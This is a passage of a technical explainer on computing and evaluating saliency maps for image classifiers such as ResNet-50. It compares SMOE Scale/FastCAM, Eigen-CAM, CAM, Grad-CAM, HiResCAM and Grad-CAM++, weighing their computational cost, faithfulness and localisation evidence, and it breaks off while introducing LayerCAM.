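# Fast saliency maps for image classifiers: computing them, testing them and using them as evidence

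## What a saliency map shows and what it costs to compute

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each region of an image by its importance to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Developers use saliency maps to check whether a classifier has learned to rely on irrelevant features. Doctors see them as coloured overlays beside a diagnosis, and forensic analysts see them beside a verdict that a photograph is fake. There are many methods for computing a saliency map, and on the same network one can take a hundred thousand times as much arithmetic as another.

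In vision research, where the term is older, a saliency map predicts where people look first in a picture. Researchers collect the data by recording viewers' eye movements, and engineers use the predictions to decide, for instance, which parts of a video frame they can compress heavily without anyone noticing. The two kinds of map share some technique. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) builds a classifier's map by combining several image scales, as the early models of human gaze did. Researchers can check a gaze prediction against recorded gaze, but they have no such record of what a classifier used, which causes much of the difficulty with classifier maps.

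### One image through a classifier

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network from a family that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced at Microsoft Research in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Saliency researchers still use it as a test network. It takes in an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in total.

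The network slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. The sums from one filter form a new grid called an activation map, which is one channel of the layer's output. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters and moves them two pixels at a time, so its output is 64 activation maps, each 112 cells wide. Four further stages produce coarser grids with more channels. Their outputs are 56 cells wide with 256 channels, 28 with 512, 14 with 1,024, and 7 with 2,048.

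Each cell in the last grid corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value depends on much more of the image. A heatmap drawn from this grid has only 49 values. Software stretches them smoothly over the photograph, which can make the heatmap look more detailed than it is.

After the last stage, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 cells. A final layer turns the averages into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which He and colleagues trained the network. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total. The run from image to output is called a forward pass. For ResNet-50 it takes 3.8 billion operations, each a multiplication and an addition.

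### The target score and its gradient

A saliency map explains a single number, the target score, which is usually the raw score for one class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) avoids using the probability because it can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. The paper gives this reason when it describes generating artificial images that score highly for a class. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph of a dog and a cat raw scores of 4 for dog and 3 for cat, so that the probability of dog is 0.73. If hiding the cat lowers the cat score to 1 and leaves the dog score unchanged, the probability of dog rises to 0.95. A map of the probability would therefore mark the cat's part of the picture as important to "dog", although viewers rarely have this kind of importance in mind.

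The gradient of the target score gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Estimating these rates by changing one input at a time would take more than 150,000 forward passes. A backward pass computes them all at once by applying the chain rule at each layer, from the score back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each pixel as their map, which they interpreted as showing the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They also warned that such a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so a map that marks a dog's face isn't wrong just because it leaves out the body.

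Their map is class-specific, so a backward pass for another class produces a different map. Some methods produce class-agnostic maps, which are the same for every class. Mundhenk and colleagues' method is one of these, since it computes its map from the strength and unevenness of the activations without using any class score, and they list this as a drawback. For the photograph with the dog and the cat, a class-agnostic map may well mark both animals. It cannot show why the classifier chose "dog" over "cat", so a caption that presents it as the reason for "dog" is wrong.

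Either kind of map can support the claim that a given target score depends on a given region, as a given method measures dependence. People often describe the maps more loosely, as showing "where the classifier attends". ResNet-50 has nothing that corresponds to a gaze, since it applies the same filters at every position and does as much arithmetic on a patch of empty sky as on the dog. In vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, "attention" refers to the weights with which the network mixes information between patches of the image. But Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) caution in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention weights give only a partial view of the flow of information and need not equal importance.

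### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from hospital systems with very different patients. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had pneumonia labels on 34.2% of its images, compared with 1.2% at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program can therefore do well without any information about the lungs. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random pneumonia image ranks above a random image without pneumonia, and 0.5 is guessing. A network they trained to tell the hospitals apart identified 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

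Suppose a pneumonia detector relies only on the token. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks what the classifier used, so a map with its bright spot in the corner is faithful, even though a radiologist would take it for a malfunction. A map that highlights the lungs would be unfaithful but plausible, where plausibility is the degree to which a map marks what a person would expect to matter. It would also do well on localisation, the overlap between a map and a region marked in advance, such as a radiologist's outline of the infected tissue. Anyone can compute this overlap from a finished map without running the classifier, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of faithfulness.

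In the real case, the token appeared in heatmaps of a network trained to name the hospital, not of a pneumonia detector. The token was also one of many clues. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in the final grid each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The pictures with one bright corner came from a further calculation that left only the most influential regions visible. A developer who relied on those pictures and cropped out the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation methods on detectors that do make a diagnosis, and found that the detectors relied on confounders, features that accompany the disease in the training images without being signs of it.

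Measured localisation can also improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI slices, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra objective that rewards heatmaps for staying consistent when the image is cropped or flipped. The extra objective moved the heatmaps towards the tumours. The brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 36.02% of slices, up from 27.24%, and the share of total heat inside the outline rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed at 0.57. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it does not establish how often localisation and faithfulness diverge.

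In the same study, both networks classified about 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the map's brightest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. The localisation figures don't show whether the maps are wrong or the classifier relies on parts of the image outside the tumour. The second explanation is possible, because earlier researchers had found that those parts can predict the type of tumour in this dataset.

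*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in explanations of language software, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The X-ray example supports this, because somebody would investigate after seeing the corner map but not after seeing the lung map. An expert's approval doesn't help much either. *CovidAID* (2020), which presents a detector of COVID-19 on chest X-rays, offers its maps partly as a check that the highlighted regions match the features a radiologist would use. However, a match would not show whether the detector used those features.

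In a removal test of a saliency map, researchers change the pixels that the map ranks highest, run the classifier again and measure how far the target score, or the probability derived from it, falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports an early experiment of this sort, which covered portions of an image to learn which ones mattered. Damage anywhere may lower the score, so the fall needs to be compared with that of a control map. For a classifier of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports the average probability of the predicted class as more and more pixels are removed. Over 200 images, it was 0.081 in the map's order and 0.211 in random order. The result also depends on the replacement strategy, meaning what the removed pixels are replaced with. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches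 of breast MRI scans black, Grad-CAM, a widely used method, scored 0.347 and random order scored 0.355. When they instead cut the patches out of the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

### Counting passes

A convenient way to measure a saliency method's computation is to count the forward and backward passes it needs for one map, beyond the forward pass that classifies the image. A forward pass through ResNet-50 takes 3.8 billion operations on both a phone and a data-centre processor, although the running times are very different. A full backward pass takes about as many operations again, and Mundhenk and colleagues put the overhead of every full gradient method at 100% or more.

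A backward pass uses more memory than an ordinary forward pass because it needs stored data from the layers it travels back through. In a forward pass, the computer can discard a layer's output once no later layer needs it. The outputs of ResNet-50's five stages come to 2.3 million values, or about 9 megabytes at four bytes each, and the layers inside the stages produce several times more. A desktop graphics card can easily hold this data for a small photograph, but the amount grows with the area of the image. Mundhenk and colleagues point to satellite pictures and small embedded devices as cases where the data for a backward pass may not fit. Their method needs about 117 kilobytes of extra memory, enough for one small map per stage and a spare copy of the largest.

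| Family of methods | Extra work per map | Extra operations on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the activation maps | Almost none | 0.01 to 0.04 billion |
| Plain gradient | 1 backward pass | 3.8 billion or more |
| Gradient averaged over 15 noisy copies | 15 forward and 15 backward passes | 114 billion or more |
| Random masking with 1,000 masks | 1,000 forward passes | 3,800 billion |
| Explainer network | 1 run of a second network, after training | Depends on the second network |

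The figures in the top row come from Mundhenk and colleagues, who put their method's overhead at 0.3% to 1.0% of a forward pass. We calculated the larger figures by multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each. Grad-CAM and its relatives are near the top of the table because they compute gradients only through the last few layers, which also makes their maps coarse. The averaging method is SmoothGrad. Mundhenk and colleagues count fifteen backward passes for it, but each noisy copy also needs a forward pass, which doubles the computation.

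*CovidAID* used a thousand masks for each X-ray, with a method called RISE that hides random parts of the image and records the classifier's scores. One batch of masked copies yields a map for every class, whereas a gradient method needs a new backward pass for each. RISE also requires no access to the inside of the network. An explainer network, which learns to output saliency maps for a given classifier, moves most of the computation into training. This saves computation overall only if the explainer is used on enough images.

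The time a method takes depends on the hardware as well as the number of passes. A graphics card can process many masked copies at once, so a masking method can take much less time than a thousand separate runs. On a device that can barely process images as fast as its camera captures them, even one backward pass per image can cause dropped frames.

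## Computing a map during the forward pass

A classifier already computes activation maps during the forward pass, so a saliency map built from them alone adds very little computation per image, although it is class-agnostic.

Mundhenk and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed the most fully described method of this kind. It scores each location with a statistic called SMOE Scale, short for Saliency Map Order Equivalence. In *Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mundhenk uses the name FastCAM for the combination of the resulting map with a class activation map, a coarse map for one chosen class.

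### Scoring one location

SMOE Scale takes a single location in one of ResNet-50's five grids of activations and reads its value in every channel, which gives a column of 64 numbers in the first grid and 2,048 in the last. None of the numbers is negative, because the network has already passed them through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If the column holds r values x₁ to x_r with mean μ, the score is

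S = (1/r) × Σ μ × log₂(μ / x_k), summed over the channels k = 1 to r.

The score is the mean activation across channels multiplied by a measure of unevenness, which is the logarithm of the mean minus the mean of the logarithms. Mundhenk and colleagues wanted high scores where activation is strong overall and peaks sharply in a few channels, because they consider that pattern informative.

Suppose there are four channels and the column is (1, 1, 1, 1). Every ratio μ / x_k is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the location scores 0. The column (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same mean, but the formula divides by zero. To avoid this, the method adds 0.000001 to every activation. The channel with activation 4 then contributes log₂(1/4), or −2, and each of the other three contributes about 19.93. The average of the four is 14.4. Multiplying it by the mean, which is 1, gives a score of 14.4.

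The size of that tiny constant can change how locations rank. If it were 0.001, (4, 0, 0, 0) would score 7.0 and fall below (20, 1, 1, 1), which has no zeros and scores 8.3 with either constant. ReLU routinely produces exact zeros, so the constant partly determines how much an inactive channel counts. Mundhenk and colleagues give no reason for its size beyond the need to avoid the logarithm of zero.

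| Activations at one location | Mean | Standard deviation | SMOE Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 14.4 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.127 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.074 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.255 |

The third and fourth rows show how the statistic differs from a standard deviation. The activations in both rows vary by the same amount, but the variation is smaller relative to the mean in (2, 3, 2, 3), and the score is lower. Doubling every activation doubles the score, as the third and fifth rows show.

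### Why only the order matters

Two maps are order-equivalent if sorting the pixels by value gives the same sequence for both. For example, squaring every value in a map of positive numbers changes the picture's contrast but not the order of its pixels, so the top 10% stay the same. A removal test uses only this order, so it gives both maps the same result. A developer can therefore leave out any slow step that doesn't affect the order.

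Mundhenk and colleagues derived SMOE Scale from the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for positive quantities. They wanted its scale parameter, which describes how widely the values spread. The usual estimate is μ / k, where μ is the mean and k is the shape parameter. Finding k takes repeated approximation from a quantity s, the natural logarithm of the mean minus the mean of the natural logarithms. Since k always falls as s rises, they replaced 1/k with s, which gives μs and avoids the approximation.

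The replacement doesn't always preserve the order of locations, although the paper claims that it does. Both scores multiply a location's mean by a second factor. Changing that factor would preserve the order if every location had the same mean, but the means differ here, so the order can change. For example, the column (10, 30, 10, 30) has a lower SMOE score than (13, 1, 1, 1), 4.15 against 4.30, but a higher gamma scale, 5.50 against 5.02. Two locations can swap only if their SMOE scores are within a factor of two, because 1/k always lies between s and 2s. Since SMOE only approximates the gamma scale, the case for SMOE Scale has to rest on how the maps perform.

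### Combining the five scales

The scores from the five grids are on different scales. To make them comparable, the method passes each grid's scores through the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with that grid's mean and standard deviation. An average location becomes 0.5, and a location one standard deviation above average becomes 0.84. The method then enlarges each grid to the size of the photograph and takes a weighted average of the five. Scores that are order equivalent can produce different results at this stage, because an average depends on the values as well as their ranks.

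Because each grid is scaled relative to its own values, almost every map has a bright region, even when the network detected very little in the photograph. A reader can compare places within one map, but can't conclude from two maps that one image contained stronger evidence than the other.

The weights that scored best are 0.18, 0.15, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.72, from the first grid to the last. The last grid supplies 40% of the map and the first two together 18%. Mundhenk and colleagues derived these weights from a separate experiment in which they blanked out parts of the activations inside the network and let the later layers adapt. When they kept only the top-scoring 2.5% of locations in the last grid, the network classified 63.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 43.0% for randomly chosen locations. In the first grid, the top-scoring locations did worse than random ones, at 56.6%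 compared with 66.4%. Random locations may preserve more of the picture because they are scattered across all of it. The crisp outlines in a finished map come mainly from the early grids, so those outlines deserve less trust than the broad pattern.

The average also doesn't show how much each scale contributed. A colour display called Layer Ordered Visualization of Information shows this through hue, which runs from violet for the first grid to red for the last. Brightness is the highest of the five values at a pixel, and a pixel that is active at every scale appears white. Its authors interpret blue areas as places that activate early filters but that the network does not use later. But hue is an average, so a pixel active only in the first and last grids appears pale green, whereas vivid green would indicate the middle grid.

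### What the speed-up includes

For ResNet-50, scoring the locations takes about 9.2 million operations, normalising takes 0.2 million, and enlarging and averaging take 1.6 million. The total is 11 million if a logarithm counts as one operation, and up to 39 million if it counts as the number of operations it takes in existing software. These totals make up the overhead of 0.3% to 1.0%. A backward pass takes 3.8 billion operations, which is 97 to 344 times as many, and this ratio is the speed-up that Mundhenk and colleagues claim.

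That division compares only the extra work and leaves out the forward pass that every method needs to classify the image. Classifying an image and computing a SMOE map takes 3.81 to 3.84 billion operations in total, while classifying it and running one backward pass takes 7.6 billion, about twice as many. SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies takes 117.8 billion operations including the original classification. That is about 30 times the SMOE total, whereas the claimed advantage, based on the extra work alone, is 1,456 to 5,181 times.

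The relevant ratio depends on the job. If a camera already classifies every frame, only the extra work of computing the map matters. For someone processing an archive of photographs, the total time matters, and computing the map during the forward pass saves about half of it compared with a method that uses a single backward pass.

### The ImageNet scores

To compare SMOE maps with others, Mundhenk and colleagues hid pixels according to each map's ranking and retrained ResNet-50 on the altered pictures. They added up its accuracies after keeping the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels, then subtracted the sum of its accuracies after removing those same pixels. A random map scores 0, because keeping a random 10% is the same as removing a random 90%.

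| Map | Accuracy with top pixels kept, summed | Accuracy with top pixels removed, summed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.43 | 3.43 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation over channels | 3.61 | 2.32 | 1.29 |
| SMOE Scale | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Smoothed gradient, 15 copies | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SMOE Scale × Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

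The plain gradient takes twice as much total work as SMOE Scale and is barely better than random here. The smoothed gradient scores higher than SMOE Scale but takes about 30 times as much work.

Most of the other gaps are small. A difference of 0.01 is an average of 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for each of the ten retrained networks. SMOE Scale trails the smoothed gradient by about one point per network, and the product in the bottom row leads it by 0.3 points. The tables give one figure per condition and don't show how much it varies between training runs, so a lead of 0.03 could be due to chance. The method's developers ran the test themselves but copied the gradient scores from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, who devised the test. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks may have affected the comparison.

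SMOE Scale beats an ordinary standard deviation by 0.01, although its lead was more consistent in the experiment with blanked-out activations. The choice of weights has a larger effect. SMOE Scale scores 1.15 with equal weights for the five grids and 1.28 with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A developer who wants a map that takes little compute could use the standard deviation and score almost as well on this test.

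The summary score also doesn't show that SMOE Scale was better at picking out a few useful places, while the smoothed gradient was better at finding everything the network could use. With only the top 10% of pixels kept, the network reached 65.4% accuracy with SMOE Scale and 63.3% with the smoothed gradient, which was slightly worse than random. With the top 90% removed, it still reached 17.7% with SMOE Scale but only 11.1% with the smoothed gradient.

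### Adding the class back

A forgery detector's SMOE map for a photograph is the same whether the detector labels the photograph fake or real. A bright patch on a face might mean that the detector responded to a trace of editing there, or only that faces activate many of its filters.

FastCAM deals with this by multiplying the SMOE map, pixel by pixel, by a class activation map. Mundhenk and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, which weights the last stage's activation maps by gradients for the chosen class. If two places both have a SMOE value of 0.9, and their class map values are 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.72 and 0.09, so only the first place stays bright. Subtracting the class map from 1 before multiplying gives what they call a non-class map, where the same two places have values of 0.18 and 0.81. This map marks regions that activated the network strongly but, according to Grad-CAM++, contributed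 little to the chosen class.

One of their examples is a picture labelled "water bottle" that the network classified as a miniature schnauzer. They judged from the maps that the network had recognised both the dog and the bottle and chosen the wrong one. In another, the network classified a picture of a pizza as a menu. The pizza was hardly bright in the maps, so they concluded that the network had not detected it. A developer would respond to these two mistakes differently, so the distinction is useful if it is correct, but they made it by eye and did not test it by changing the pictures. In a forgery detector, the non-class map for "fake" would not be evidence for "real", because activity outside one class's map need not support the other class.

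The combined map looks sharper than its class information, which in ResNet-50 comes from a grid of 49 cells. The fine detail inside each cell comes from the class-agnostic map, so an outline that follows the edge of an altered object doesn't show that the edge influenced the classifier's output. Combining the maps also takes more computation than the SMOE map alone, because Grad-CAM++ needs a partial backward pass that the overhead of 0.3% to 1.0% does not include.

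### Eigen-CAM

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) presented another map that needs only the forward pass. The method arranges the last convolutional layer's activations in a table, with a row for each location and a column for each channel. For ResNet-50 the table would have 49 rows and 2,048 columns. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the set of channel weights that captures as much of the table as possible. The map is the weighted sum of the channels at each location.

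Suppose the table has two channels. A dog covers two locations and activates the first channel with values (4, 4, 0, 0), while a cat covers one location and activates the second with (0, 0, 3, 0). The dog's channel accounts for more of the table, so the first component puts all its weight there, and the map is (4, 4, 0, 0), with no trace of the cat. The cat appears only in the second component, and the calculation doesn't show which component goes with which class.

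The same thing happens with real photographs. *CAManim* (2023) shows Eigen-CAM highlighting the dog when the target class was the cat, and reports a negative score for that map in a removal test. It concludes that Eigen-CAM works well on pictures with a single subject and otherwise requires the user to choose the component. Choosing the component that matches the expected object guarantees a plausible-looking map. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect contribution to the class prediction.

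Muhammad and Yeasin tested how well Eigen-CAM locates objects. In each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, they drew a box around the map's largest bright area and compared it with the marked object. With VGG-16, Eigen-CAM's error rate was 47.67%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-101, an older class activation method did better, at 48.34% to Eigen-CAM's 55.26%. They took most of the figures for other methods from another paper, and those figures covered only correctly classified pictures, while Eigen-CAM's covered all of them.

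The Eigen-CAM paper also tests pictures altered with noise too faint for people to notice, which made VGG-16 give a wrong answer. Grad-CAM's maps changed, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical, and the paper describes this stability as robustness. It is robustness if the map is used to locate an object, but a serious weakness if the map is used to explain the classifier, because it gives no hint of why the answer changed.

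### Independent tests and later use

Independent removal tests of the SMOE map on its own are hard to find. In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) compared thirteen methods, including Eigen-CAM and two versions of FastCAM, using a design that a developer can copy. They pasted a green rectangle into the corner of half the pictures in a traffic-sign set and trained networks to distinguish the pictures with the rectangle from those without it. The rectangle is the only systematic difference, so when a picture contains it, the brightest pixels of a good map should fall inside it. This is still a localisation measure, but it comes closer to faithfulness than most because the experimenters know what the network had to learn.

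SMOE Scale has also been applied to medical data. In *Two-step interpretable modeling of Intensive Care Acquired Infections*, Lancia, Varkila and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on minute-by-minute vital signs from 5,075 intensive-care admissions to give a risk score for infection. They used SMOE Scale to find the most salient stretches of each 24-hour record, then grouped patients by those stretches. They describe the stretches as the most salient for the prediction, but SMOE Scale is computed without the risk score, so a stretch could have high saliency whether it raised the score, lowered it or had no effect on it.

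Mundhenk, at Livermore, describes an intended use at the National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory. Networks there track the outcome of repairs to optical parts, and a map could help operators spot a false alarm. The public code was last changed in September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories.

The nearest evidence for forensic work concerns a different forward-only map. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested 18 maps on a detector of AI-generated product photographs, but did not include FastCAM or Eigen-CAM. One of the 18, called patch_anomaly, is a forward-only map that marks the patches whose internal representation differs most from the image's average. On 200 locally edited photographs, blurring the regions it ranked highest lowered the detector's raw score by 0.051 more than blurring random regions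 did (95% interval 0.029 to 0.075). The corresponding difference was 0.176 for occlusion, which hides one region at a time and reruns the detector. On 60 fully generated images, the difference for patch_anomaly was only 0.005, with an interval that included zero. Each patch_anomaly map took 109 milliseconds to compute, compared with 45 seconds for occlusion.

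## Computing a map from gradients

Gradient methods can compute a saliency map for a specific class, which SMOE Scale and Eigen-CAM cannot do. Gradient methods differ mainly in how far back towards the image they compute the gradient. Class activation maps usually stop at the network's last grid of activations, so they are quick to compute but coarse. Pixel-level maps continue to the image itself, which takes at least one full backward pass and makes them detailed but noisy.

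### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It applies to networks that end as ResNet-50 does, by averaging each channel over the grid and passing the averages to one linear layer. Let A_k(i,j) be the activation of channel k in cell (i,j), Z the number of cells, and w_k the weight that the linear layer gives channel k for the chosen class. Leaving out a constant, the raw score is

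s = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) × Σ_ij A_k(i,j).

Since this is all addition and multiplication by fixed weights, the order of the sums doesn't matter, and the same score is

s = (1/Z) × Σ_ij M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(i,j).

The values in the map M average to the raw score, so a cell's value shows exactly how much that cell adds or takes away. For example, if two channels have weights 2 and −1, a cell with activations 1 and 3 gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it lowers the score. On ResNet-50, the map takes 2,048 multiplications for each of 49 cells, about 100,000 in all. It needs no backward pass because the weights are already stored in the network.

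In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the map for "dome" covers the rounded top of a building and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

CAM's drawback is that many networks don't end in the layers it needs. VGG-16, an older network, passes its last grid through several fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. To use CAM on such a network, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the network further, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting map explains the rebuilt network, so it can't be used to explain the original.

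### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild. Instead of reading a channel's weight from the final layer, they calculate it from the gradients of the raw score with respect to that channel's activations:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i,j).

The map is Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j), with negative values set to zero. Computing it takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass that stops at the chosen grid. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.51%, slightly below the 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt network. The original network also had a lower classification error than the rebuilt one, 30.38% against 33.40%.

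Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero to keep only the features that raise the chosen score, and localisation got worse without this step. But it also removes information a reader may want. In a forgery detector, the resulting map for "fake" doesn't show which regions lowered the "fake" score, and the map is blank if every cell lowered it.

Programs labelled "Grad-CAM" can produce different maps because they don't all perform the same calculation. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found some implementations that average only the positive gradients and others that start from the probability instead of the raw score.

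### When averaging the gradients changes the map

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i,j) = Σ_k ∂s/∂A_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j).

On a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the objection makes no difference. In the formula for s, raising any one activation in channel k by 1 raises the score by w_k/Z, so every cell in the channel has the gradient w_k/Z. Grad-CAM averages these Z identical gradients and multiplies the channel by the result, while HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is the same number. Before any clipping, both maps are therefore the CAM map divided by Z, and rescaling the colours removes that factor. It therefore doesn't matter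 which of the three methods is used on the last grid of ResNet-50, and CAM needs no backward pass.

The methods give different maps when gradients differ within a channel. This happens if the final layer has a separate weight for each cell, if several layers follow the grid, or if the user chooses an earlier grid. For example, suppose a single channel on a two-by-two grid has activation 4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, and its gradients are −1 in the top-left cell and 1 in the other three. If one linear layer follows, these gradients are its weights, and the top-left cell contributes −1 × 4 = −4 to the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives the cell a value of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it highlights a cell that lowers the score.

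| Method | Weight on the top-left cell | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 0.75 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.5 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | −1 | −4 |

*MetaCAM* (2023) gives the same warning, that averaging can turn negative gradients positive and highlight the wrong areas.

Draelos and Carin compared the maps on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, using two networks that end in one linear layer without average pooling. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used is always zero. This follows from their proof rather than from a separate measurement, because for these networks the HiResCAM map is itself the reference. The Grad-CAM maps were less faithful but more plausible. Forty-two online workers judged 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes they found the Grad-CAM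 maps larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the outlined objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) defend the averaging in *CAMERAS*. They argue that individual gradients are so sensitive that a small change in activation can greatly alter a cell's weight and mislead the viewer. This problem doesn't arise when one linear layer follows the grid, because the gradients are then fixed weights that don't change with the image. It is more serious when several layers follow or at earlier grids, where HiResCAM's guarantee no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the last grid, and each cell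 draws on pixels well outside its own patch.

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses photographs that show several objects of one class. Its hypothetical example is a grid of 80 cells in which three channels each detect part of what the class score depends on. The channels are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, with an activation and a gradient of 1 in each active cell. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the part detected by the third channel almost vanishes from the map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and multiplies each by its own factor before adding them up. The factors are meant to give small areas a fairer weight.

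Lerma and Lucas dispute the derivation. The equation that should determine the factors has one condition per class and far more unknowns than that, so it has infinitely many solutions. They also show that the formula most programs use simplifies to

factor(i,j) = 1 / (2 + g × T),

where g is the gradient in the cell and T is the channel's total activation. In the imagined example this works fairly well, since the three weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. In a real network, g × T is usually tiny. For a sample photograph in VGG-16, most values lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which puts the factor at about one half, and the factors clustered around one half over 10,000 images as well. With a constant factor, the weights return to the proportions 15 : 4 : 2, and small areas fade just as they do in Grad-CAM. Occasionally the denominator comes close to zero, and Lerma and Lucas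 recorded factors as extreme as −1,398,101.

They conclude that Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with positive gradients, and that this restriction explains why Grad-CAM++ often does better than Grad-CAM in tests. The restriction has a large effect on ResNet-50, where all the gradients in a channel have the same sign, so Grad-CAM++ drops every channel that counts against the class. The cell with activations 1 and 3 and weights 2 and −1 has a CAM score of −1 but gets a positive value from Grad-CAM++. A bright area in such a map contains some evidence for the class, but the evidence against it in the same place may be stronger. FastCAM inherits this problem from Grad-CAM++.

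### The coarse grid and attempts to refine it

Jalwana and colleagues point out that when software enlarges a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels, interpolation supplies 99.9% of the finished map. The usual method blends neighbouring values, giving nearer ones more weight. A single bright cell among dark ones becomes a soft blob about 64 pixels wide, whether the network responded to a scratch five pixels long or to an object that fills the cell. Two small features inside one cell also become a single blob. The brightest point shows which of the 49 cells had the highest value, but its position within that cell means nothing. Drawing the map as 49 plain squares would be less misleading, though it would look cruder.

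A finer grid can help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, which increased its final grid from 7 to 14 cells across. The share of pictures in which the network failed to name the object and draw a correct box around it fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, although classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They also added a layer and trained the network further, so the finer grid may not explain the whole improvement.

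LayerCAM looks for detail in earlier grids. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, combine maps from several layers, from coarse to fine. Within one layer, as *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) sets out, the map is

L(i,j) = Σ_k max(0, ∂s/∂A_k(i,j)) × A_k(i,j).

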